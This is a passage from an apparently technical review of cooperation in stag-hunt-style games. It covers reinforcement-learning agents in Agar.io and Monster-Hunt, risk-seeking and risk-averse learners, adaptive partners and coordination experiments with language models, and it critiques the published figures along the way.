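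The agents' behaviour supports the same conclusion. After fine-tuning, RPG agents averaged about 2.0 cooperative catches in both settings, while attacks rose from 0.5 in the standard setting to 0.9 in the aggressive one. The higher reward therefore doesn't come from more joint hunting. Tang and colleagues attribute it to a combination of joint hunting and mutual sacrifice, in which each partial meal counts as an attack. Rewards in the aggressive setting would be higher even for identical behaviour, because agents lose no reward when they lose mass.

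Some risk remains in the aggressive setting because an agent that loses all its cells can earn nothing more. This loss of later points is the only part of the rewards that teaches the victim's side of the network to avoid a larger partner. The temptation to attack is also undiminished, so RPG's success there is better evidence that it can get agents to pass up a tempting short-term reward.

Other researchers who train agents on Agar.io have also penalized death. *Sampled Policy Gradient for Learning to Play the Game Agar.io* (2018) bases the penalty on the mass the agent held. Mohamed and colleagues return a dead agent to the game with a mass of 25 and count the difference as a loss, so an agent that dies with a mass of 200 receives a reward of −175. They do this so that agents can't use death to start again without a penalty.

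In the standard setting, even the cooperative agents attacked each other about once for every four cooperative catches. They attacked more often than agents trained in the ordinary way, which averaged about 0.3 attacks. This may simply be because agents that hunt side by side have more opportunities to attack. "Cooperative" here means that the agents often hunt near each other, even if they also attack each other.

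### Is it a trust dilemma?

The temptation to attack makes Agar.io look more like a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt. Whether it is a prisoner's dilemma over a whole episode depends on how much an attacker loses later. The empirical test from Leibo and colleagues can help measure that loss.

Tang and colleagues did not run this test, but data from one of their experiments allow a rough version of it. While evaluating an adaptive agent, they also paired fixed cooperative and competitive agents with a partner that changed its behaviour halfway through the episode. The table gives each fixed agent's average reward in the second half.

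| | Cooperative partner | Competitive partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative agent** | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| **Competitive agent** | 1.1 | 0.8 |

These payoffs form a stag hunt. Fear is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0, and greed is 1.1 − 3.6 = −2.5, so the competitive agent earned much less from a cooperative partner than the cooperative agent did. The cooperation threshold is 1.0/(2.5 + 1.0), or about 0.29. Cooperation would then be risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, which fits the finding that a few ordinary restarts often do well. The negative reward shows that losing mass reduced an agent's reward, as it does in the standard setting.

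The estimate is rough because the first half of the episode affects how large the agents are at the start of the second. A more serious problem is that the competitive agent had learned to hunt apart and attack when it could, not to exploit a cooperative partner. An agent trained to exploit one might stay close, help with the hunting and attack once its partner had grown large. If it earned more than 3.6, the game would have greed over the whole episode too, and joint hunting would not be an equilibrium.

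The aggressive setting has no such table, and it may not be a social dilemma by Leibo and colleagues' definition, which requires mutual cooperation to yield more reward than an even chance of exploiting the partner or being exploited by it. The standard setting easily meets this condition, since mutual cooperation yields 3.6, far above the average of 1.1 and −0.2. In the aggressive setting, agents that take turns eating parts of each other may well get more reward than agents that only hunt together.

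A direct test would be to freeze a cooperative agent and train a new agent against it to maximise the new agent's own reward. Later work on similar games has not run this test. Zhou and colleagues left Agar.io out of their tests. *GoBigger* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a larger Agar-like platform where agents cooperate within teams and compete between them, so the agents know from the start who their allies are. The version by Mohamed and colleagues has a single learning agent among scripted opponents, so that agent has no learning partner to trust or betray.

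## How a learner's attitude to risk changes the outcome

Sharing or altering rewards changes what agents receive during training. Another approach leaves the rewards alone and changes how an agent evaluates uncertain results. Ordinary reinforcement learning is risk-neutral because it compares average returns. A risk-averse agent also avoids actions whose results vary a lot, while a risk-seeking agent gives extra weight to the best results.

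### Risk and the cooperation threshold

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −5, hunting the stag brings either 4 or −5, while taking the hare brings either 3 or 1. Suppose an agent values each action at its average return minus k times its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If the partner hunts with probability p, the standard deviation is 9√(p(1 − p)) for the stag and 2√(p(1 − p)) for the hare. Hunting is then better if

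p − p* > k√(p(1 − p)).

This holds in every stag hunt, because the difference between the two actions' spreads, (a − c) − (b − d), equals the denominator of p*. With k = 0.5, the agent needs its partner to hunt with probability 0.958 instead of 0.857. With k = −0.5, which turns the penalty for variance into a bonus, a probability of 0.614 is enough.

Changing the agent's attitude to risk removes neither equilibrium, because returns don't vary when the partner always hunts or never does. It affects only the equilibria's basins of attraction.

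A bonus for variance is a crude form of optimism, since it rewards bad surprises as well as good ones. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead uses the entropic risk measure, which values an uncertain reward R at

(1/β) log E[e^(βR)].

With a positive β, high rewards count for more than low ones, and as β approaches zero the measure becomes the ordinary average. The paper derives the measure from an explicit definition of optimism, in which a policy's value is the highest reward the agents could get by changing their joint behaviour, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the change.

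The paper covers only teams with a shared reward, but the measure is easy to apply to a stag hunt. Replacing every payoff x in the formula for p* with e^(βx) gives the new threshold. With β = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.857 to 0.350. Lowering the payoff for hunting alone from −5 to −100 then raises it only to 0.362, because e^(βx) is already close to zero at x = −5.

In the paper's gridworld, two agents get the largest reward by meeting at one position, but lose 10 points if one of them slips to a neighbouring position. Another meeting position gives a smaller reward but is safer. Risk-neutral agents spent most of their time at the safer position, while optimistic agents spent most of theirs at the one with the larger reward. This experiment used exact values instead of values estimated from play.

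In a second experiment, agents learned from samples to balance a ball on a table that they held at opposite ends. The best optimistic version averaged 169.2 points over ten runs, compared with 167.1 for ordinary independent Q-learning. The Q-learning scores had a standard deviation of 4.1 between runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Learners that discount bad results

Researchers built optimistic learners long before anyone described them in terms of risk. Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it part of the way towards each new result. The fraction it moves is the learning rate. In *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat use two rates, such as 0.1 for better-than-expected results and 0.01 for worse ones. They do this because a good action can bring a punishment when a teammate makes a mistake, and an agent should not abandon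 the action too quickly.

With these rates, good results count ten times as much as bad ones. In the stag hunt, this divides the odds at which hunting becomes worthwhile by ten. Odds of 6 to 1 become 0.6 to 1, so the threshold falls from 0.857 to 0.375. But with a payoff of −100 for hunting alone, the odds are still about 10 to 1, down from 101 to 1.

| How the agent judges returns | Threshold with c = −5 | Threshold with c = −100 |
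|---|---|---|
| Average minus half a standard deviation | 0.958 | 0.9996 |
| Average | 0.857 | 0.990 |
| Average plus half a standard deviation | 0.614 | 0.785 |
| Hysteretic, with rates of 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.375 | 0.910 |
| Entropic, with β = 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.362 |

Matignon and colleagues tested their method, hysteretic Q-learning, on team games. In a matrix game with severe penalties for mismatched actions, ordinary Q-learning ended at the best joint action in 12.1 percent of 3,000 trials, compared with 99.5 percent for hysteretic Q-learning. They also trained two predators on a 10-by-10 grid, where a joint capture earned 37.5 points and an attack without support lost 25. The hysteretic learners did as well as a single learner that controlled both predators, while ordinary independent learners did worst.

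Ignoring bad results altogether works less well. In a game with two equally good joint actions, a learner that never lowered its estimates coordinated on one of them only 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 99.8 percent for the hysteretic learner. A learner that ignores mismatches cannot tell which action its partner is likely to choose.

Lenient learning makes optimism temporary. In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) start with agents that judge an action mostly by its best results, then gradually shift them towards the average. A bad result early on probably means that the partner was still exploring, but later it is better evidence about the action itself.

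The usual method gives each action in each situation a temperature T, which falls every time the agent tries that action there. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the temperature controls the probability that the agent ignores a result that would lower its estimate of the action's value. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) gives the formula for this probability, called leniency, as 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant. Suppose K is 1, and T starts at 5 and falls by 10 percent with each attempt. The agent then ignores about 99 percent of these bad results at first, 46 percent after 20 attempts and 3 percent after 50.

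Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, modelled lenient learners with replicator dynamics and mapped their basins of attraction in two coordination games. *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners in Multiagent Systems* uses the same approach and finds that leniency makes the best outcome more likely, which it attributes to more accurate estimates of what actions are worth. These estimates are too high for the partner's current behaviour, but they can be closer to what an action will earn once the partner has learned its part.

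Choosing when to reduce leniency is harder in games with many steps, because an agent may visit a situation often, and so lose its leniency there, before it has learned to coordinate in later steps. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) therefore lowers the temperatures only after an episode ends, on a schedule fixed in advance.

Optimism also causes trouble when the game itself is random. Wei and Luke point out that the highest rewards an agent sees may be due to luck. An optimistic learner treats low rewards caused by chance the same way as low rewards caused by a partner that hunts badly, although only the partner may improve.

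### Risk-seeking agents in Monster-Hunt and Escalation

*Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* applies risk-seeking to selfish agents. Its method, ARSP, learns the distribution of an action's possible returns instead of only their average. It then adds two bonuses to the average when choosing an action:

- The first is a reweighted average in which the best returns count for more. At one setting of the weights, for example, an even chance that the partner hunts counts as 84 percent.
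- The second grows with the spread of the returns above the median, so it ignores variation among the worst results.

Both bonuses shrink during training, so in the end the agent chooses by average return alone. The game's rewards never change.

The paper motivates this with a theorem about policy gradient in the one-shot game, which gives the chance of reaching the stag equilibrium as (1 − p*)². This is the chance that both agents start above the threshold p*. When p* is at least one half, the exact chance of reaching the equilibrium is twice as large, but the argument for the method does not depend on the difference.

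The first test was a ten-round stag hunt with payoffs of 2 for a joint hunt, 1 for a hare and −10 for hunting alone, so p* is 11/12. Over five random seeds, ARSP agents learned to hunt together in every round. None of the comparison methods did so reliably. One of them also favoured high returns, but it sampled from a distorted distribution instead of adding a bonus as ARSP does, so the way an agent seeks risk matters too.

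In Monster-Hunt, where meeting the monster alone carries a 10-point penalty, ARSP agents learned to stay together and wait for the monster. Most of the comparison methods settled on collecting apples. In tests with a cooperative partner, an ARSP agent averaged 21.4 points per 20-step episode. The earlier estimates for an episode of that length were about 24 points for waiting in a corner and 52 for chasing the monster, so ARSP agents learned to cooperate, but probably not in the highest-scoring way.

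The paper's Escalation uses different rules from the version by Tang and colleagues. The penalty for following the light alone is 1.5L instead of 0.9L, where L is the length of the streak, and episodes last 30 steps instead of 50. After a lone step, the light reappears at random and play continues.

ARSP did clearly better than the other methods here too. With a cooperative partner, it averaged 11.3 points, possibly from several short streaks. Following the light throughout would earn nearly 30.

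Removing the first bonus made training slower and less stable and lowered the final reward. Removing the second made no difference in Monster-Hunt but hurt performance in Escalation, where agents earn nothing until they find the light together. An agent with neither bonus, and without the part of ARSP that predicts the partner's actions, failed to learn a good policy in either game.

### Risk aversion in the Dynamic Stag Hunt

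*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (March 2026) studies the opposite attitude. The goal is to train agents whose policies do not change abruptly when their value estimates are slightly wrong, even if this loses some reward.

The paper builds on the quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still give every action some probability. In the risk-sensitive version, each player also values its return at

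−(1/τ) log E[e^(−τR)],

where the average is over the partner's possible actions and a larger τ means more risk aversion. The players are at equilibrium when each is responding to the other in this way. With enough randomness and risk aversion there is only one equilibrium, so a learning algorithm no longer has to select among several.

The Dynamic Stag Hunt adapts a game from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. Two agents move around a 9-by-9 grid for 75 steps. Stags lie in the four corners and hares lie near the starting points. An agent picks up an animal by walking over it, and can swap it for the other kind. When both agents carry something and stand next to each other, either can trigger an exchange. As before, two stags earn each agent 4 points, a hare earns its carrier 2, and a lone stag earns nothing. Both agents then return to a starting point empty-handed.

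Under this risk measure, stag is the better choice in a single exchange only if the partner hunts stag with probability above 1/(1 + e^(−2τ)). This threshold is one half for a risk-neutral agent (τ = 0) and 0.88 at τ = 1. Any risk aversion therefore makes hare the better choice against a partner who picks each animal half the time.

The experimental results match this prediction. Agents with little risk aversion converged to exchanging stags, with a combined return near 60, while strongly risk-averse agents converged to exchanging hares, with a combined return near 20. If each group made only one kind of exchange, these returns correspond to about 7.5 stag exchanges and 5 hare exchanges per episode. The agents exchanging hares therefore earned less per exchange and completed fewer exchanges, even though hares are closer.

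In the paper's definition, a larger τ means more risk aversion, but in its experiments, the agents with large values hunted stags and the paper describes those with small values as risk-averse. The experiments probably use the inverse of the theory's τ, since the risk-neutral version also learned to exchange stags. Each result comes from a single training run, which is weak evidence when the threshold is one half.

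The risk-averse agents did gain some protection. When the researchers made a partner repeat one fixed action part of the time, agents that had learned to exchange hares kept most of their return, while those that had learned to exchange stags lost much more.

### Keeping cooperation once agents find it

Two agents that have learned to hunt together must keep doing so while both still explore and update their policies. Suppose each chooses to hunt but sometimes acts at random, picking either action with equal probability. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −5, a risk-neutral agent keeps choosing to hunt as long as its partner acts at random less than 2/7 of the time. If hunting alone pays −100 instead of −5, the limit falls to about 2 percent. Agents that reach the better equilibrium through temporary optimism can therefore fail to stay there if the optimism fades before their behaviour is reliable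 enough.

*The Price of Paranoia*, from April 2026, calls this the "Optimist's Hangover". It argues that a risk-neutral agent mistakes its partner's exploration for desertion, stops hunting, and cannot recover once its own probability of hunting falls below p*. The claim that it cannot recover is too strong for two learners. In the earlier example with a threshold of 6/7, an agent that hunted 80 percent of the time recovered because its partner always hunted.

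The paper shows that making agents cautious about variable returns makes cooperation harder to keep. Its proof uses the same penalty on the standard deviation as the calculation above. The conclusion is right, but the formula for the new threshold wrongly divides the increase by the difference between the payoffs for hunting together and hunting alone. In the paper's example, with payoffs of 5 and −5, this makes the increase ten times too small.

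The paper proposes being cautious about updates instead. The agent keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often its partner hunts, and calculates a trust factor:

trust factor = 1 / (1 + β p̂(1 − p̂)).

Each update depends on the difference between the reward and a baseline, which is the agent's average past reward. The new method multiplies this difference by the trust factor, but only after the agent has hunted the stag. With β = 1, the factor is 0.8 if the partner hunts half the time and 0.92 if it hunts nine times in ten. Another rule raises β when rewards fall and lowers it when they recover.

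The paper claims that a positive β always lowers the cooperation threshold. Its proof starts from the condition

m + t(Q − m) ≥ h,

where m is the baseline, t the trust factor, Q the average value of hunting and h the value of a hare. If m equals h, this reduces to Q ≥ h and the threshold does not change. If the agent has been earning more than a hare is worth, the threshold falls, and if it has been earning less, the threshold rises.

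For payoffs of 5 for a joint hunt, 2 for a hare and −5 for hunting alone, p* is 0.7. With β = 1, an agent used to earning 5 points needs a partner that hunts about 63 percent of the time, while an agent used to earning 1 point needs about 72 percent. The trust factor can therefore help agents keep cooperating, but it may make cooperation slightly harder to find. The paper's formula gives a threshold of 0.68 for this game, but its table of predictions lists 0.58.

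The experiments do little to settle the matter, because the paper is inconsistent about the sign of β:

| Part of the paper | What it calls β = 1 | What it calls β = −1 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of the trust factor | Cautious, weakens updates after hunting | Risk-seeking, strengthens them | A positive β should help cooperation |
| Main experiments | Risk-seeking | Risk-averse | β = 1 keeps cooperating, β = −1 ends with hares |
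| Comparison of risk attitudes in the appendix | Risk-averse | Risk-seeking | β = 1 falls to about 50 percent cooperation under heavy noise, β = −1 stays above 90 percent |

The results could fit together if caution applied to returns in the appendix and to updates in the main experiments. The paper presents the appendix results as evidence about returns, but this would not explain why the labels are reversed in the main experiments. Risk-neutral agents in the appendix kept cooperating more than 90 percent of the time with 40 percent partner noise, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they collapse.

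The partner in the main experiments changed its strategy at random at every step instead of learning from what the agent did. In the noisiest test, the agent with β = 1 hunted stag more than 92 percent of the time. This shows that the agent persisted, but not that two learners can sustain cooperation. If the partner were equally likely to choose either action and the payoffs were 5, 2 and −5, the agent would earn an average of 0 from hunting stag and 2 from hunting hares.

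### What optimism costs

An optimistic agent takes longer to give up on a partner that will never cooperate. Suppose a hysteretic agent values the stag at 4 and the hare at 1 when its partner stops hunting for good. With a learning rate of 0.01 for bad results, it needs 41 failed hunts before it values the stag below the hare. An ordinary learner with a rate of 0.1 needs four, and an agent that ignores every bad result never stops hunting. Each failed hunt earns 6 points less than a hare would have, so the hysteretic agent loses 246 points before it switches and the ordinary learner loses 24.

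An optimistic agent can lose even more in the long run with a partner that cooperates occasionally. With β = 0.5, an agent using the entropic measure prefers hunting with a partner that joins in 40 percent of the time. Hunting then earns an average of −1.4 points per round, 3.2 fewer than the 1.8 it would earn from hares. This loss continues unless the agent becomes less optimistic or the partner cooperates more often, much as it does for a prosocial agent whose partner does not adapt.

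ARSP's bonuses fade, but its agents can still end up with a policy that suits only a cooperative partner. In the ten-round stag hunt, a trained agent that could not predict its partner's actions scored −100 against a defector, which means it hunted the stag alone in every round. By then it could no longer learn from rewards. Continued training on predicting the partner's actions raised the score to 0.65, still well below the 10 points it would have earned by hunting hares. In Monster-Hunt, adding this prediction training only reduced the loss from 15.0 to 12.1 points per episode, although an agent there can always avoid the monster.

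## Cooperating with an unfamiliar partner

The methods described so far train and test the same pair of agents. An agent that cooperates reliably with its training partner may still fail with another equally skilled agent, because these games have several cooperative equilibria and the two agents may have learned different ones.

Suppose one Monster-Hunt pair has learned to wait in the upper left corner and another pair in the lower right. By the earlier estimate, each agent earns about 60 points per episode with its own partner. If the pairs swap partners, every agent stands alone in its corner, and the monster reaches one of the two about every 2.5 steps, or about 20 times in 50 steps. Each agent therefore loses about 20 points. In Escalation, an agent that stays for ten joint steps loses 4.5 points if its new partner has learned to leave after five.

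To avoid such losses, an agent has to infer its partner's equilibrium from the partner's actions. This is impossible in a one-shot game, because the agent chooses before seeing its partner act. It can rely only on how common cooperative partners are, and should hunt if their share is above p*.

### Training against a varied set of partners

Tang and colleagues train an adaptive agent to make this inference. Training under altered rewards gives them many policies, and they choose a set that includes at least one for each equilibrium they found. They draw a partner at random from this set for every episode. The partner's policy stays fixed while the new agent learns by PPO to maximise its average reward across the partners.

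The agent's recurrent network carries a memory from step to step, so its actions can depend on everything the partner has done in the episode. Its input does not include a label identifying the partner. With such labels, the agent could learn one response for each label and would have no way to respond to a partner without one.

The value function receives the partner's identity. In ten rounds of the stag hunt, a good agent earns almost 40 points with a partner that always hunts and 10 with one that never does. A value function that cannot distinguish these partners predicts about 25 points for both. The agent's actions then look better than expected with the first partner and worse than expected with the second, regardless of what it does. Including the partner's identity in the value function's input removes this error. PPO needs the value function only during training, so the finished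 agent can play with partners it has never met.

### The ten-round stag hunt

Tang and colleagues trained an adaptive agent against four policies in the ten-round stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, −50 and 1, then tested it with four partners they had written by hand. One was tit-for-tat, which hunts the stag in the first round and then copies the agent's previous action. The scores below are calculated from the reported numbers of stag hunts.

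| Partner | Rounds in which the agent hunted stag (standard deviation) | Agent's average score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stag | 9.3 (0.8) | 39 | 40 |
| Always hare | 3.6 (4.3) | −174 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 7.3 (3.8) | Depends on the order of actions | 40 |
| Random | 5.4 (3.5) | −114 | 20 on average |

The agent clearly exploits only the first of its four partners, although Tang and colleagues conclude that it exploits all four. With a partner that always took hares, the agent lost about 174 points, when it would have earned 10 by taking hares too.

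The standard deviations suggest that training sometimes worked and sometimes failed. If they measure variation across three training runs, as they do elsewhere in the paper, the result with the always-hare partner is consistent with two agents that soon stopped hunting and one that hunted in nearly every round. The result with tit-for-tat is consistent with two agents that always hunted and one that mostly took hares.

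The agent has a different weakness with the random partner, which hunts half the time. That is far below the threshold of 51/52, so the agent should never hunt with it. An agent that hunted first and then copied its partner's last action would hunt 5.5 times on average, close to the 5.4 that Tang and colleagues report. Copying works with partners that always do the same thing, but one joint hunt is poor evidence that a partner will hunt again.

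An agent can learn what a fixed partner does, while losing little, by taking a hare first. If the partner hunts the stag, the agent earns 1 point less than it would have by joining the hunt. An agent that starts with the stag earns 51 points less than it would have with a hare if the partner doesn't join. An agent that takes a hare first and then matches a fixed partner earns 39 points with a stag hunter and 10 with a hare hunter.

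The same caution works badly with a tit-for-tat partner, which responds to an opening hare by taking a hare in the next round. To restore cooperation, the agent would then have to hunt alone once and lose 50 points, more than it could regain in the remaining rounds. It does best by continuing to take hares, for a total of 12 points instead of the 40 it would have earned by hunting from the start. How an agent should test its partner therefore depends on which partners it is likely to meet, and training teaches it to expect the ones in the training set.

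### Monster-Hunt and Agar.io

For Monster-Hunt, Tang and colleagues trained the agent with partner policies from four sets of reward weights and tested it with partner policies from four others. Both groups covered the same four types of behaviour, so the test used new partners of familiar types. The table gives averages per episode, with standard deviations for joint catches. The points follow from the rewards of 5, −2 and 2.

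| Partner's behaviour | Joint catches | Agent met monster alone | Apples | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts together with the agent | 20.9 (0.8) | 0.4 | 3.3 | 110 |
| Always moves towards the monster | 16.3 (19.2) | 1.2 | 12.4 | 104 |
| Approaches the monster but avoids the agent | 14.2 (18.0) | 2.2 | 10.9 | 88 |
| Eats only apples | 2.7 (1.0) | 2.2 | 13.6 | 36 |

The first and last rows are good evidence that the agent adapted to its partner. It mostly hunted with the cooperative partner and mostly ate apples with the partner that mostly ate apples. It rarely met the monster alone in either case.

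The middle rows are much less certain, because the standard deviations exceed the averages. The published deviations may also contain an error. If three runs average 16.3 joint catches with a standard deviation of 19.2, at least one run must have had 37 or more. But even if two agents started every chase from the centre of the board, they would need about 1.5 steps per catch, which allows only 33 catches in an episode.

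In Agar.io, the adaptive agent trained with one cooperative and one competitive partner, and each stayed for a whole episode. In the test, Tang and colleagues switched the partner to the opposite type halfway through a 350-step episode. When the new partner was competitive, the adaptive agent scored 0.7 points in the second half, almost as much as a fixed competitive agent (0.8). When the new partner was cooperative, the adaptive agent scored 2.5, compared with 3.6 for a fixed cooperative agent and 1.1 for a competitive one.

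Tang and colleagues call both results close to those of the best fixed agents. This is fair for the first result, but in the second the adaptive agent earned 30 percent less. Some loss is unavoidable, because the adaptive agent had to notice the change, whereas the fixed agents took over at half-time with the right strategy and an empty memory. The adaptive agent was also slower to benefit from a friendly partner than to protect itself from a hostile one, although with three runs this difference could be due to chance.

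The main text probably swaps the labels of the cooperative and competitive partners. It attributes the cooperative partners to the original rewards and the competitive ones to fully shared rewards, but in the same setting, the original rewards usually led agents to hunt apart and shared rewards led them to cooperate.

### Partners that make mistakes

Inference is harder when a partner's actions sometimes differ from its intentions. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) study agents that estimate a partner's intended action separately from the action they observe. If 5 percent of actions go wrong and an agent is 90 percent sure that its partner means to cooperate, one observed defection lowers that probability to 32 percent. It stays above one half only if the agent was more than 95 percent sure beforehand.

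In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, agents that inferred intentions did better than agents that treated every action as intended. But when two of them played each other, cooperation collapsed as the error rate rose from 10 to 15 percent, because each began to interpret the other's responses to errors as hostility. Their advantage was smaller in a stag hunt, where Mahadew and Shock consider intentions less relevant to the decision. For example, if hunting alone has a payoff of −50, a partner that always means to hunt but fails more than once in 52 rounds is not worth joining.

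### Ad hoc teamwork

Ad hoc teamwork is the general problem of getting an agent to work with teammates it has never met, without a plan agreed in advance. In the N-agent version, a designer controls some members of a team but not the others, and the number of each varies between episodes.

McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, test this on a predator stag hunt adapted from Böhmer and colleagues' game. As before, catching a stag takes at least two adjacent predators, and the whole team receives a penalty for a failed attempt. The grid also has hares, which one predator can catch alone. Each predator sees only the cells near it. Predators that make a catch leave the grid for the rest of the episode, so a partner that takes a hare can no longer help catch a stag.

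McAlinden and colleagues compare two versions of the critic, or value function, during training. One receives only what the controlled agents have observed and done, while the other also receives the histories of the uncontrolled partners. The controlled agents never receive the partners' histories, so the comparison tests an idea similar to Tang and colleagues' use of partner identities.

Both critics provably give the correct estimate of an action's advantage on average if their own predictions are accurate, but one critic's estimates can vary more than the other's. In a small example of this, two controlled agents and four partners each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 point if all six choose the same number. In some episodes each partner chooses 0 with probability 0.9, and in others each chooses 1 with probability 0.75.

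If the controlled agents both choose 0 in 80 percent of rounds and both choose 1 otherwise, a critic given the partners' histories reduces the variance of the estimate for choosing 0 from 0.221 to 0.124. If they choose 0 in 20 percent of rounds, the critic raises the variance to 0.281, because it predicts more reward with partners that favour 1, and those partners are a poor match for an agent choosing 0.

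The same reasoning is more favourable for hunting in the one-shot stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −5. An agent that hunts gets 4 if its partner also hunts and −5 if it doesn't, a difference of 9 points. Subtracting the prediction of a critic that knows the partner reduces this difference to at most 7, however often the agent itself hunts.

In the predator stag hunt, agents learned faster with the critic that saw the partners' histories, under both learning algorithms that McAlinden and colleagues tried. After training with one of these algorithms, they also earned higher average returns with all four types of fixed partner:

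| Partner type | Increase in return | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| Second | 0.38 | 0.0004 |
| Third | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The evidence for an improvement is good with three partner types and weak with the fourth. The p-values may be too small because the tests treat each pairing of a trained agent and a partner as independent, although many pairings share the same agent. The returns also combine stags and hares, so part of the improvement may come from catching hares more efficiently.

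### Stag hunts among language models

Language models can also play stag hunts with partners they have not trained with. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, play for 20 rounds. Choosing hare earned an agent 12 points, while choosing stag earned it 20 if all ten agents did so and nothing otherwise.

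Suppose an agent expects each of the other nine to choose stag with probability q, independently of one another. Choosing stag is worth 20q⁹ on average, so it is the better choice only if

20q⁹ > 12, or q > 0.6^(1/9) ≈ 0.945.

Each agent therefore has to expect every other agent to choose stag with a probability above about 94.5 percent. With only one partner, 60 percent would be enough.

The agents could not exchange messages, but after each round they learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many agents had taken hares. Ilami and Heydari then varied the number of links in the group, each of which let one agent see another's past actions. They measured the group's total reward, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per round. A group that always hunts the stag earns about 2,566 points, and one that always takes hares earns about 1,540.

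Without links, the groups averaged 2,082 points over twelve runs, so they hunted successfully much of the time. With all 90 possible links they averaged 2,408, but Ilami and Heydari found no significant trend across the numbers of links they tested. When they compared individual runs, runs with every link were slightly more likely to score below runs with none than above them. The higher average may therefore reflect fewer disastrous runs rather than better results in a typical run.

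It makes sense that links had little effect, because the agents already knew how many others had taken hares, and who took them hardly matters in a hunt that requires everyone. But agents did respond to the peers they observed. After accounting for an agent's own last action, seeing all of those peers choose stag instead of hare raised its estimated probability of choosing stag by 66 percentage points.

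Such imitation can also spread failure. With an average of 25 links, groups earned 1,857 points if the links stayed constant and 1,247 if most of the information came late in the game. The second score is lower than the reward for always taking hares, so some agents must have kept hunting stags while others did not. The difference between the two scores could be due to chance, but it fits poorly with Ilami and Heydari's description of the game as one where the model coordinates under almost any conditions.

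The 94.5 percent figure also assumes that the agents choose independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model with the same instructions. If the other nine always all made the same choice, an agent would need only 60 percent confidence that they would choose stag.

### Messages and wording

Groups of different models can do much worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested four-player groups in which each agent earned 10 points if all four hunted the stag, 3 for hunting a hare, and 0 for a failed stag hunt. Hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff if each of the other players does so with a probability above 0.3^(1/3), or about 67 percent, a much lower threshold than in the ten-agent game. Yet four different models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, never cooperated when they could not communicate.

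Groups of two pairs of models, each pair from one family, cooperated 52.2 percent of the time without messages. This fits the idea that similar models coordinate more easily. When each agent could send one word before choosing, the rate rose to 96.7 percent for groups of four different models and 100 percent for the two pairs. The words were cheap talk, meaning that sending one did not reduce an agent's payoff or bind it to a choice.

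The instructions may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Madmoun and Lahlou describe hunting hares as safe and ask the models to consider the risk of a failed hunt. Ilami and Heydari tell their models that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on the stag. These statements don't change the payoffs, but either could change what a model expects the others to do. The studies also differ in group size and models, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from the instructions.

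A third experiment shows how unstable the choices can be. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, gave pairs of models a stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which p* is only 1/3. Over ten rounds, the models changed their action between consecutive rounds this often:

| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.3% | 10.1% |
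| Granite 3.3 8B | 80.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 25.1% | 24.6% |

Independent random choices would change at most half the time, so Qwen and Granite were systematically alternating. Lorè and colleagues suggest that these models may tend not to repeat their last answer. Both players would earn more by always hunting the stag than by alternating. Messages made Qwen much steadier but had almost no effect on Falcon, and they made Gemma less steady when the instructions presented the game as a social or team interaction.

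Other experiments vary the risk of cooperating or the information agents receive. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, whose title gives its main finding, includes two stag hunts from 2026 with thresholds of 2/3 and 3/4. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) corrupts the public record of earlier actions but keeps it separate from the agents' original choices. This matters because a group can appear to stop cooperating when only the reports of its actions have changed.

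### Choosing from a description

A policy gradient agent has to learn the value of a joint hunt by trying it, and early failures make it less likely to try again. The language models in these experiments read the payoffs before their first choice, so they can choose stag in the first round without ever having caught one. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether trial and error would lead learners to the same equilibrium.

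The models' parameters also stay fixed during play, and only the text they receive changes as the game's history grows. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), which uses the same four-player payoffs as Madmoun and Lahlou, each five-round game begins with a fresh prompt and an empty history, so a group that fails in one game is no less likely to cooperate in the next. The thresholds calculated above show when an agent with a given expectation should choose stag, but a model may choose stag without having formed any such expectation.

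Written lessons can nevertheless carry pessimism from one game to another. Madmoun and Lahlou had models play short prisoner's dilemmas and other games, then gave them strategic lessons that another model had written about the results. In a later game where players contribute to a shared fund, these models earned 27.4 percent less than models that had played no earlier games. Models that played the same sequence of games but received only neutral advice earned more than either group, so the loss came from the lessons rather than from playing the earlier games.

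A description is also less useful when cooperation takes skill. In all these experiments, an agent does its part of the hunt by picking one of two options, whereas in Monster-Hunt two agents have to reach the same moving target at the same time. This may be why one model Xu and colleagues tested there scored poorly even though it often tried to hunt with its partner.
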